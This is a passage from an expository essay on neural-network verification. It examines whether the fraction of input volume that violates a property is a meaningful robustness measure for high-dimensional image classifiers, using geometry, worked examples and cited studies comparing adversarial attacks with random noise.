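# Is the share of violating input volume a meaningful robustness measure in high dimensions?

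## What is a violation fraction, and what is it meant to tell us?

Quantitative verification measures how often a neural network breaks a stated requirement across a range of inputs. It grew out of formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that the network never breaks the requirement. The result is usually the share of the input range's volume on which the network breaks the requirement, with every input counting equally. If each input consists of two numbers, this is a share of an area and is easy to interpret. An image classifier's input consists of thousands of numbers, one for each pixel value. Volume behaves so oddly in that many dimensions that it is unclear whether the share still measures robustness, the network's ability to keep its output correct when its input changes a little.

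### Networks, properties and regions

A trained network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns a few others. The dimension n is 784 for the 28 by 28 greyscale digits of MNIST, 3,072 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A property is a requirement on the output that should hold for every input in some set, called the input region. For example, a property might require that an image keeps the label "three", or that an aircraft never steers towards another.

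The most common region surrounds one correctly classified input, the clean input, and contains everything within a radius ε of it. An L∞ box lets each input value change by up to ε independently, so it is a cube with sides of length 2ε. An L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to ε. An input in the region that the network classifies differently from the clean input is an adversarial example. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that the radius has to suit the task, because a negligible radius may not reflect the network's real robustness and a very large one may allow changes that give the picture a different correct label. These regions are local, whereas a global region covers the whole input domain, such as every position and speed that two aircraft could have.

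Worst-case verification determines whether the property holds everywhere in the region. In the standard formulation, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still uses, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if it finds one and UNSAT if it proves that none exists, which means the property holds. In terms of distance, the network is worst-case robust at radius ε exactly when the distance d from the clean input to the nearest violation is greater than ε.

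### From yes or no to a proportion

The violation fraction, v, keeps the region and the property but measures an amount. Write R for the region and V for the set of inputs in R that violate the property. Then

v = vol(V) / vol(R),

where volume means area in two dimensions and the corresponding quantity in n. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, turn this into a statement that a tool can prove or refute. Their quantitative property has three parts: an input set I, a set O of acceptable outputs and a proportion p. A network satisfies (I, O, p) if

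vol({x in I : f(x) is in O}) / vol(I) ≥ p,

which is the same as v ≤ 1 − p. Their running example is a network with two inputs that assigns points on a 2 by 2 grid to four parking lots. If I is the square of the first lot and p is, say, 0.9, the property holds when the network labels at least 90% of that square's area as the first lot.

Counting every input equally is a choice. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, began with something more general, an input model: a probability distribution q from which inputs or perturbations come. They used a function s(x) that is zero or positive whenever x violates the property. For a classifier, s is the highest wrong score minus the right one. Their measure is the probability of a violation,

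P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} q(x) dx,

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a violating input and 0 otherwise. If q is uniform over the region, the integral is v. It need not be uniform, and Webb and colleagues suggest that q could also give more weight to violations that do more damage.

One minus this probability is called probabilistic robustness in most recent work. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, compares it with three worst-case problems: whether a violation exists in the region, how large the radius can grow before one appears, and which violation gives the highest prediction loss. He also describes a global version, which averages the local probability over a distribution of whole inputs. Early in 2025, Zhao wrote that nobody had built a benchmark for probabilistic robustness; *PRBench* (2025) supplied one that November. The definition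 has barely changed. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) takes it from Webb and colleagues, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies it to medical images. There is less agreement on how to model the inputs, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) starts from the case where the distribution of perturbations is unknown.

### Why a single counterexample seemed too little

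*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi et al., 2023) gives a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and requires its output to be at least zero. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so a verifier returns SAT and stops. Of the 10,201 points on a grid over the inputs with steps of 0.01, 8,951 violate the requirement, so the violation fraction v is 87.7%. The verifier would also return SAT for a network with only one violating point on that grid.

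Webb and colleagues found the other extreme when they tested 500 properties of a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of these, 172 had counterexamples. For eight of those 172, ten billion uniform random samples turned up no violation, and only multi-level splitting, a sampling method for rare events, found any. The same SAT verdict therefore covered both failures that plain sampling measured easily and failures with a probability of around one in ten billion or less.

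Webb and colleagues defended the fraction on practical grounds. A large network that recognises objects in the path of a car will almost certainly have some counterexample, and even if it had none, proving this would be infeasible. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the car. If the application tolerates some level of risk, they argued, it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below that level. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticises SAT answers for networks that choose an agent's actions.

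The idea also arose separately in computer security. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) argues that because training is partly random, some adversarial examples are to be expected, and an analyst needs to know whether there are many. Its tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values. Such a network can be written as a formula of propositional logic. NPAQ combines this formula with one describing the violation and passes the result to a model counter, a program that estimates how many assignments of true and false satisfy a formula. Dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the fraction. The paper notes that this implicitly treats all inputs as equally likely, and it leaves weighted counting to future work.

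For their robustness experiment, they shrank MNIST digits to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels and took 30 test images. They then flipped pixels in each image and counted how many of the resulting variants each of four network designs misclassified. With up to two flipped pixels, an image has 5,051 variants including itself, and the average violating share ranged from about 10% to 16% across the designs. With five flipped pixels, it ranged from 22% to 39%.

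The counts are weak evidence about which network design has the smaller violating share. At four flips, the share is 17.48% for a network with one hidden block and 16.28% for a network with two. At five flips the order reverses, with 22.27% for one block and 24.04% for two. According to the paper's text, the one-block network has the fewest adversarial examples throughout, but the four-flip figures in its table contradict this. Neither order is reliable, because by default NPAQ guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, at 80% confidence, and four of the thirty counts for the two-block network at five flips timed out.

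Model counting suits discrete inputs. For continuous inputs, a tool can divide the region into pieces where the property either always holds or always fails, then add up their volumes. However, *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) reports that one exact method for polytopes (flat-sided bodies) works efficiently only up to around 10 dimensions. Sampling inputs at random and counting the violations takes less computation. A tool can also bound the fraction, for example by filling part of the safe set with polytopes, as in the parking example, or by carrying probability bounds through the network's layers, as *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes.

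### Distance and fraction can disagree in two dimensions

The clean input is at the origin, and the L∞ box of radius 1 around it is a square of area 4. Network A has violations only where x₁ is between 0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ is between −0.05 and 0.05. This region has area 0.01, so v = 0.01 / 4 = 0.25%, and the nearest violation is at distance 0.1. Network B has violations wherever x₁ is 0.6 or more. That strip has area 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so v = 0.8 / 4 = 20%, and the nearest violation is at distance 0.6.

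| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d to the nearest violation | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| v in the box of radius 1 | 0.25% | 20% |
| v in the box of radius 0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Probability of a violation under Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 per input | 3.0% | 0.13% |

The following figures are all correct, but which network looks worse depends on how the input is perturbed. Someone who can choose the input needs to move it by only 0.1 to break network A. If a faulty sensor instead scatters inputs evenly over the box of radius 1, network B fails 80 times as often as network A. Halving the radius removes all of B's violations but leaves A's pocket of violations in place. Under Gaussian noise, which mostly stays close to the clean input, A fails more than 20 times as often as B.

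*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar pair of classifiers and describes a case where the fraction is the right guide. Randomized smoothing is a defence that replaces a classifier's answer with its most frequent answer under random noise around the input. The first classifier's nearest violation is farther away, but violations fill most of the ball, so smoothing gives the wrong label. The second has a closer violation but mostly correct surroundings, so smoothing gives the right label. Anyone choosing a classifier to smooth should therefore compare fractions and can ignore d.

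### Five jobs for one number

Smoothing is a special case because the defence itself samples the noise. In other settings, a reported fraction could be used to support several different claims, and it may be good evidence for some of them but useless for others.

- It might predict the failure rate in use. Marzari and colleagues read their violation rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action. Zhao is more cautious. Safety engineers work with failures per hour or per demand, and to get from a local probability to such a rate they need, among other things, the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the deployed system actually receives.

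- It might bound the distance to the nearest violation. Network A shows that a small v does not guarantee a large d, even in the plane. Webb and colleagues conceded that where an effective adversary exists, the closest counterexample may matter more than the prevalence of counterexamples. There is some evidence on the other side: Baluta, Chua and their co-authors found that adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which the fraction stays certifiably below a small threshold, correlates strongly with the distances that attacks achieve.

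- It might rank networks. Two SAT verdicts give no ground for preferring either network, and a ranking could be useful even if the fractions meant little in absolute terms. It would have to survive a change of radius, though, and the order of networks A and B does not.

- It might say how hard violations are to find. For uniform random search the answer is exact: the expected number of tries is 1/v, which comes to 400 for network A and 5 for network B in the box of radius 1. An attacker who uses the network's scores to steer the search is doing something else, and 1/v says nothing direct about how long that takes.

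- It might stand in for a proof. A fraction of exactly zero nearly would. A continuous network that violates a property by some margin at one point also violates it in a small neighbourhood, which has positive volume, so v = 0 leaves room only for borderline cases such as exact ties between scores. Sampling cannot establish an exact zero. It can support the claim that v is below some threshold, with a stated confidence, and Webb and colleagues call such a property "probably-unsatisfiable". *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that a guarantee of this kind, extended over many inputs, becomes a probability about a probability about a probability.

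## Where does the volume of a high-dimensional box or ball lie?

Networks A and B had only two inputs, so a sketch shows how much of the square each part takes up. For 784 inputs, a sketch is misleading. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, and almost all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies many times ε from the clean input at its centre. But if we fix a direction and then pick a random point in either shape, only a small part of the point's distance from the centre lies along that direction.

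### Volume near the surface

Shrinking a shape to 99% of its size multiplies its extent in every dimension by 0.99. An area falls to 0.99² of its old value and an n-dimensional volume to 0.99^n. The outer 1% of the radius holds the rest:

share of the volume in the outer 1% = 1 − 0.99^n.

For n = 5 this is 4.9%. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it is 99.96%, and for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is all but 4 parts in 10^14.

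The lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* give the general result that if the outer shell takes up a fraction δ of the radius, the part inside it holds (1 − δ)^n of the volume, which is at most e^(−δn). A shell only a few times 1/n of the radius thick therefore holds nearly all the volume. An exercise in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) states that more than 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 5/n of its radius. For MNIST (n = 784), that is the outer 0.64%. Half the volume lies in the outer 0.09%, compared with the outer 13% in five dimensions. A random point in the ball is on average nε/(n + 1) from the centre, or 0.999ε for MNIST, so sampling an L2 ball uniformly is almost the same as sampling its surface.

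The formula also holds for a box, but being near the surface means less there, because a point is in the outer 1% of a box as soon as a single input value has changed by more than 0.99ε. In a random perturbation of an MNIST digit, about 8 of the 784 pixels change by more than 0.99ε, and about 8 others change by less than 0.01ε. At least one pixel almost certainly comes close to its limit, but the perturbation as a whole is not extreme.

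### The ball inside the box

An L2 ball of radius ε fits exactly inside the L∞ box of radius ε and touches the middle of each face. In two dimensions it is a circle that fills 78.5% of its square. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, derives the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 as π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1). The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for even n the denominator is simply (n/2)!. The box around this ball has sides of length 2 and volume 2^n, so

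share of the box inside the ball = π^(n/2) / (2^n · Γ(n/2 + 1)).

A ball inscribed in an n-dimensional cube fills a share π^(n/2) / (2^n · Γ(n/2 + 1)) of the cube's volume, whatever its radius. For n = 5 the share is 16.4%. For n = 784 the numerator is about 10^195 and the denominator is 2^784 · 392!, or about 10^236 · 10^848, so the share is about 10^-889.

The ball's share of the box collapses because a point is in the ball only if the squares of its n changes add up to at most ε². For a random point in the box, each change is uniform between −ε and ε, so its square averages ε²/3 and the sum averages nε²/3. This average exceeds ε² from four dimensions on and reaches 261ε² for MNIST, where n = 784. To land in the ball, a random point would need nearly all of its 784 changes to be unusually small at once. In practice, a program that samples the box will therefore never test a point of the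 L2 ball with the same radius.

Taking the square root gives the typical length of uniform noise in a box, ε√(n/3). This is 1.3ε for n = 5, 16.2ε for MNIST and exactly 32ε for CIFAR-10. The length varies little around this value. The squared length has a standard deviation of ε²√(4n/45), which for large n gives the length a standard deviation of about 0.26ε, regardless of dimension. Nearly all random points in the MNIST box are therefore between 15.4ε and 17ε from the clean image. Vershynin proves more generally that a random vector with independent, well-behaved coordinates stays in a shell whose thickness does not grow with n.

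In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) report accuracies under attack at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise drawn uniformly from boxes with these radii has a Euclidean length of about 4.85 for MNIST and 1.0 for CIFAR-10. Reading the CIFAR-10 radius as a Euclidean distance of 0.03 from the image therefore underestimates the distance to the sampled points by a factor of 32.

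Random points are also far from one another. The average squared distance between two independent points is twice a point's average squared distance from the center, so they are typically ε√(2n/3) apart, or 22.9ε for MNIST. Even in a very large sample, no point has another close by.

### Is the volume in the corners?

People often summarise this by saying that the volume of a high-dimensional cube is in its corners. Ball writes in his lectures that the volume "tends to lie in its corners", where the distance from the centre is close to √n times the inscribed radius, and not in the middle of the faces. He supports this by calculating an average radius of the cube over all directions, which is about √(2n/(πe)), or 0.48√n, times the inscribed radius. For MNIST this is 13.6ε, compared with ε at the middle of a face and 28ε at a corner. So the volume does not lie near the middle of the faces,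 but the average radius is less than half the distance to a corner.

On average, a random point is as far from its nearest corner as from the centre. If x is the change to one input value, its size |x| is uniform between 0 and ε. The nearest corner changes that value by ε in the same direction, so the remaining gap, ε − |x|, is also uniform between 0 and ε. This holds independently for all n values, so the two distances have the same distribution. Both are typically 16.2ε for MNIST.

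A box has 2^n corners, and the part of the box within ε of one corner is 1/2^n of a ball of radius ε. Together, these parts have the volume of one such ball, so the points within ε of at least one corner fill the same fraction of the MNIST box, 10^-889, as the points within ε of the centre. The popular saying is correct only if "corner" means everything outside the inscribed ball, which includes almost every point of the box, and most of those points are far from every corner.

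### Little movement along any one direction

If we pick a direction, such as the one that brightens every pixel equally, and draw a random point from the region, how far along that direction does the point lie?

For the ball, the average squared distance from the centre is nε²/(n + 2). No direction is special, so each of n perpendicular directions receives an equal share of it, ε²/(n + 2). The standard deviation along any one of them is therefore

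ε/√(n + 2),

which is 0.38ε for n = 5 but only 0.036ε for n = 784. Ball shows that the distribution along a direction is approximately normal and that about 96% of the volume lies in a slab some two standard deviations thick on either side of the centre. For MNIST, 96% of the ball lies within 0.074ε of any flat cut through its centre that someone cares to choose.

The volume lies near the surface, yet it also lies close to every cut through the centre. Ball points out that this is odd, because the cuts meet at the centre, so volume close to all of them would seem to be close to the centre too. Both facts hold because small distances in many perpendicular directions combine into a large one. A point that moves about 0.036ε from the centre in each of 784 such directions ends up 0.036ε × √784, or roughly ε, away from it.

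In the box, each input value has a variance of ε²/3. For a direction with components u₁, …, u_n whose squares add up to 1, the variance of the movement is (u₁² + … + u_n²)ε²/3, so the standard deviation is

ε/√3 ≈ 0.58ε

in every direction and every dimension. Since the total length grows as √n, the part along any one direction shrinks to 1/√n of it, or one 28th for MNIST.

How small 0.58ε is also depends on how far the box reaches. Along the axis of a single pixel the box ends at ε, so 0.58ε is a large movement. Towards a corner it extends to 28ε, and random points use almost none of that room. Ball gives a bound that limits how often a larger movement occurs. Rescaled to a box of radius ε, it says that

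P(movement along a fixed direction > t, either way) ≤ 2·exp(−1.5 t²/ε²).

With t = 3ε, the probability is below 3 in a million. This bound holds only if the direction is fixed before the point is drawn, because the movement along the line from the centre to the point is the full 16.2ε.

If each pixel of an image can change by up to ε, the average brightness can change by anything from −ε to ε. For points drawn uniformly from the box, the standard deviation of this change is ε/√(3n), where n is the number of pixels. That is 0.26ε with five pixels and 0.021ε with 784. In an image with many pixels, uniform noise therefore changes individual pixels substantially but leaves the average brightness almost constant.

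### Concentration of measure

The same thing happens with functions that are not linear, as long as they do not change too steeply. A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

for all inputs x and y, where |x − y| is their Euclidean distance. Moving the input by some distance then changes the output by at most L times that distance. Concentration of measure means that such a function stays close to one value on almost the whole region, even if it takes very different values elsewhere.

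Ball's version is for the surface of a sphere. With radius ε and constant L written in, and M for the median of g, it reads

share of the sphere where |g − M| > t ≤ 2·exp(−n t² / (2ε²L²)).

The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality, a lower limit on how much a set grows when it is expanded to include every point within a given distance. The value of g can differ by as much as 2εL between opposite points of the sphere. With t = 0.1εL, the right-hand side of the formula is greater than 1 for n = 5, so it gives no information. For n = 784, the exceptions cover at most 4% of the sphere, and for n = 3,072, at most about 4 parts in 10 million. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) states the theorem with the average of g instead of the median, and Vershynin extends it to the solid ball and the cube.

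Ding and colleagues give an explicit constant for the unit cube. Rescaled to a box of radius ε, their result implies

share of the box where |g − M| > t ≤ 2·exp(−π t² / (4ε²L²)).

This bound does not depend on n, but the largest possible difference in g between two points grows with n, because opposite corners of the box are 2ε√n apart. On the MNIST box, g can differ by up to 56εL between two points, yet it stays within 3εL of its median on at least 99.8% of the volume. In five dimensions the same bound is unremarkable, because g can differ by at most 4.5εL.

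| | n = 5 | n = 784 (MNIST) | n = 3,072 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volume in the outer 1% of the radius | 4.9% | 99.96% | all but 4 × 10^-14 |
| Share of the box inside the inscribed ball | 16.4% | about 10^-889 | about 10^-4390 |
| Average distance from the centre, ball | 0.83ε | 0.999ε | 0.9997ε |
| Typical distance from the centre, box | 1.3ε | 16.2ε | 32ε |
| Typical distance from the nearest corner, box | 1.3ε | 16.2ε | 32ε |
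| Distance from the centre to a corner, box | 2.2ε | 28ε | 55.4ε |
| Standard deviation along a fixed direction, ball | 0.38ε | 0.036ε | 0.018ε |
| Standard deviation along a fixed direction, box | 0.58ε | 0.58ε | 0.58ε |
| Largest possible difference in g between two points, box | 4.5εL | 56εL | 111εL |
| Upper bound on the share of the sphere where g is over 0.1εL from its median | none | 4% | 0.00004% |

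The scores of ordinary image classifiers are Lipschitz functions of the pixels, so these bounds apply to s, the highest wrong score minus the right one. If the median of s over the box is −5εL, at most 3 billionths of the volume violates the property, and if the median is +5εL, all but at most 3 billionths does. The violation fraction can be far from both 0 and 1 only when the median is within a few εL of zero. This range widens with L, so for a network whose scores can change steeply, the bound may allow almost any fraction. The bound also limits only the volume of the exceptional points, not their distance from the clean input.

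## Can a violation be close by and still fill almost none of the volume?

It can. In a network with many inputs, half of the allowed perturbation may be enough to change the answer even though less than 10^-100 of the box's volume violates the property. A linear classifier is the simplest example because we can calculate both the distance to the nearest violation and the violating fraction of the volume.

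### The same weakness with 5, 784 and 3,072 inputs

Suppose a classifier averages its n input values and switches to the wrong class when the average rises ε/2 above its value for the clean input. The region is an L∞ box of radius ε around that input. Raising every value by ε/2 flips the answer, and no smaller change can, because the average never rises by more than the largest change to a single value. The nearest violation is therefore at d = ε/2, whatever n is. This matches the general rule for a flat boundary in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), where the L∞ distance is the size of the score at the clean input divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here the score has size ε/2 and the n weights of 1/n sum to 1.

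For the fraction, write each change as ε(2V − 1), where V is uniform between 0 and 1. The average change reaches ε/2 exactly when the n values of V add up to at least 3n/4. With n = 5 the sum has to be at least 3.75, which by symmetry is as likely as a sum of at most 1.25. The points with non-negative coordinates and a sum of at most 1.25 form a corner-shaped body of volume 1.25⁵/5!. Five small pieces of it, each of volume 0.25⁵/5!, stick out of the unit cube, so

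v = (1.25⁵ − 5 · 0.25⁵) / 120 = 2.5%.

For n = 784 the same method leads to nearly 200 huge terms with alternating signs, and a large-deviation bound, the Chernoff bound, is more practical. Let U₁, …, U_n be the changes divided by ε, each uniform between −1 and 1. A violation means U₁ + … + U_n ≥ n/2. For any t > 0, the expression exp(t(U₁ + … + U_n − n/2)) is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs and is positive otherwise, so its average is at least v. Because the changes are independent, the average is a product of n equal factors:

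v ≤ (e^(−t/2) · sinh(t)/t)^n.

The factor is smallest at t ≈ 1.797, where it equals 0.6646. Each additional input therefore cuts the bound by about a third. For large n, a standard correction turns the bound into a close estimate:

v ≈ 0.6646^n / (1.98√n).

| | n = 5 | n = 784 (MNIST) | n = 3,072 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest violation | 0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| Violation fraction v | 2.5% | about 10^-141 | about 10^-547 |
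| Chernoff bound | 13% | about 10^-139 | about 10^-545 |
| Gaussian tail | 2.6% | 3 × 10^-130 | 4 × 10^-503 |

Someone sampling the MNIST box would never see a violation, and even a specialised method might miss it, because a share of 10^-141 is below the 10^-109 at which Webb and colleagues stopped their rare-event sampler.

The last row of the table approximates the average change as normally distributed with standard deviation ε/√(3n). This works well in five dimensions, but it gives a fraction more than 10^11 times too large for n = 784 and more than 10^44 times too large for n = 3,072. A normal curve closely matches the average of many independent changes within a few standard deviations of the centre, but the boundary here is 24 standard deviations away for MNIST and 48 for CIFAR-10. That far out, it matters that no single change can exceed ε. The normal curve has no such limit and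 even gives a positive probability to an average change of 2ε, which is impossible. The normal tail shrinks roughly like e^(−0.375n) and the true fraction like e^(−0.409n). The difference of 0.034 per input matters little with five inputs, but with 784 it adds up to about 26 in the exponent. Both the normal estimate and the true fraction are too small to measure by sampling, so the error affects only people who calculate with such fractions, for instance to work back from a fraction to a distance.

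### Fractions from different dimensions are not comparable

Half of the allowed perturbation flips each of the three classifiers in the table, so they are equally vulnerable in relative terms. Ranking them by v would put the CIFAR-10 classifier ahead of the five-input one by a factor of more than 10^545. Ranking by v can even put the more vulnerable classifier ahead. An equal-weight classifier with 784 inputs and v = 10^-100 flips after 43% of the allowed perturbation, while the five-input classifier, with v = 2.5%, flips after 50%.

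Dividing −ln(v) by n corrects for dimension among classifiers that weight many inputs equally, giving 0.414 for n = 784 and 0.410 for n = 3,072, but it fails when the weights differ. Franceschi and colleagues point to a classifier that uses only the first input value. If that value has to rise by ε/2 to flip the answer, then v is 25% for every n, because a quarter of the interval from −ε to ε lies above ε/2. Two MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs and the same distance of 0.5ε can therefore have fractions of 25% and 10^-141. A classifier that averages only five of the 784 pixels has the 2.5% shown in the first column. The fraction depends heavily on how many inputs share the influence on the score, but that number doesn't affect the L∞ distance in any of these examples.

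This matters for training criteria with a fixed tolerance. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose training networks to be correct on all but a share ρ of the perturbations around each input. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training, and they value ρ for its direct practical interpretation. When they required correctness on 99% of an L∞ box around CIFAR-10 images, their method beat all the alternatives they tested by six percentage points. But with ρ = 1%, the five-input classifier above fails the criterion, while the 784-input classifier passes with a violating share about 139 orders of magnitude below the limit. ρ is a share of perturbations in both cases, but it doesn't imply the same thing about the distance to a violation.

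### How much longer random noise has to be

We can also fix the fraction of violating volume and ask how large the region has to be. Suppose a flat boundary is at Euclidean distance d from the clean input. An attacker who moves straight towards it needs a change of length d. Random noise of length η moves the input only about η/√n in that direction, as in the ball of the previous section, so the noise has to be roughly √n times as long as the attacker's change to cross the boundary with any regularity.

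Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this for linear classifiers. They took the largest noise length at which at most a share p of random directions flips the answer. For p below 1/12, this length divided by d lies between

√n / √(2 ln(2/p)) and √n / √(1 − 12p).

With p = 1%, the limits on the ratio are 0.31√n and 1.07√n. A normal approximation, which is safe at this distance from the centre, gives 0.43√n.

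They illustrate the theorem with artificial images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are slightly brighter overall, so a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels. They chose the brightness difference so that a change of length 0.1 flips the classifier's answer at every image size. At 2,500 pixels, the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long.

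Their measurements on real images agree well with the approximation. They scaled all images to length 1 and trained support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as they can from the training examples. A linear machine that distinguished the digits 4 and 5 in MNIST changed its answer after an adversarial change of length 0.08 on average, but still gave the same answer after random noise of length 0.97. The ratio is 12, which matches 0.43√784. For aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, the lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, and their ratio of about 24 matches 0.43√3,072. Machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries had similar gaps. They left out machines with a radial kernel, because these often give one class small pockets and the other class all the remaining space. Noise of any length may then fail to flip an image of the second class, so the ratio has no upper limit.

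Neural networks also have curved boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the √n ratio still holds if the boundary curves little enough. They also studied an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. This attacker's best perturbation is about √(n/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. If m is 1% of n, that factor is only 10, whereas fully random noise has to be about 400 times as long as the unrestricted perturbation for a typical ImageNet photograph.

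They tested the prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images each: LeNet, an early digit-recognition design, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. The average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10. These 2016 measurements cover random subspaces down to n/100 dimensions, but not single random directions. This gap matters because the curvature the theorem permits shrinks in proportion to m/n, so the theorem requires a much flatter boundary for a single random direction than for any case in their table.

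For L∞ boxes, Franceschi and colleagues found that the ratio is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. That quotient is √n for equal weights, 1 for a classifier with a single relevant input and about 0.8√n for weights that point in a random direction. In the worked example with 784 inputs, the box would have to become about 11 times as wide before 1.5% of its volume violated the property. To test the theory, they fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier and used it to make predictions for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were close for every noise shape they tried. They also applied the theory to rounding errors, which behave much like uniform noise in a box. As predicted, the network's classification stayed the same for most photographs when only three bits encoded each colour value, although the images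 were visibly distorted.

### What newer measurements add

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial attacks with random noise on individual images. They trained small convolutional networks to separate pairs of classes and also used two pretrained ImageNet networks. For each image, they used a gradient-based attack to search for a perturbation that changed the classification. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from L2 balls with radii of 2, 5 and 10 times the attack's length, and recorded whether any of them changed the classification. The table gives results on test images, with the median over class pairs for the first three datasets. The last three columns cover only images for which the attack succeeded.

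| Dataset | Inputs | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by noise, 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

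An image counts as flipped if even one of the 2,000 perturbations succeeded, so the violation fractions are far smaller than these percentages. Noise at twice the attack's length produced almost none of the violations that the attack had revealed.

Sutton and colleagues explain the result with the half-space model, which treats everything beyond a flat boundary as violating. For a ball of radius ε they prove that

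v ≤ ½ (1 − d²/ε²)^(n/2).

With d = ε/2, the bound is 24% for n = 5 and 5 × 10^-50 for n = 784. The flat-boundary model matches the direction of the experimental results but not their size. For CIFAR-10 at 10 times the attack's length, a flat boundary would give each random perturbation about a 1 in 70 million chance of flipping an image's classification. At that rate, 2,000 perturbations per image would flip fewer than one image in 30,000, but in the experiment they flipped 40.6% of images.

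Part of the difference may come from the attack, which searched along one direction and could have missed a closer violation. If the nearest violation of a CIFAR-10 image were 0.6 times as far away as the one the attack found, and the boundary were flat, 2,000 perturbations would find a violation about half the time. This explanation is much less plausible for ImageNet, where the attack would have had to overestimate the distance more than tenfold for the images that flipped. For those images, the boundary probably curves towards the input, or other violating regions exist. Numbers such as 10^-141 are exact for the linear classifier, but for a real network, an estimate that assumes a flat boundary at the attack's distance can be too small by many orders of magnitude.

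*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* has the newest figures and, like *PRBench*, lists accuracy under attack next to accuracy under noise. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 had 0.00% accuracy against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, but its probabilistic robustness at the smallest noise scale was 49.82%. A version trained on examples from a simpler one-step attack scored 0.01% against PGD and 88.88% under noise. The attack radius and the noise scale are separate settings, so these results do not give a ratio of distances. They confirm that a network can have a violation within the attack radius of practically every test image and still answer correctly for most random perturbations.

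The two measures also rank networks differently. Training on PGD examples gave 45.80% accuracy against PGD and 77.03% probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale. The paper's own training method, which gives less weight to the most extreme examples, gave lower accuracy against PGD (32.53%) but higher probabilistic robustness (80.62%).

### When a small fraction does exclude a violation

A flat boundary favors volume measures because the violating set extends to the edge of the box. In the two-dimensional comparison, Network A had a square pocket of violations with sides of 0.1 in a box of radius 1. If the network instead has n inputs and the pocket is an n-dimensional cube with the same sides, still 0.1 from the clean input, the violating fraction is (0.1/2)^n. That is 0.25% for n = 2, about 3 × 10^-7 for n = 5, and about 10^-1020 for n = 784. The pocket could be even smaller, so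 an upper bound on the fraction can't rule out a violation if the bound is above zero, unless we know more about the network.

A limit on how steeply the score can change is enough. Let s again be the highest wrong score minus the right one, and suppose that changing every input value by at most r changes s by at most L·r. This L is defined relative to the largest change to any single input value, so a constant for Euclidean distance, as in the previous section, has to be multiplied by up to √n before it can be used here.

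Now suppose that some input x* in the box violates the property by a margin m, so that s(x*) = m > 0.

1. Every input whose values all differ from those of x* by at most m/L has a score of at least m − L·(m/L) = 0, so it violates the property too.
2. These inputs form a cube around x* with sides of 2m/L. Part of it may lie outside the box.
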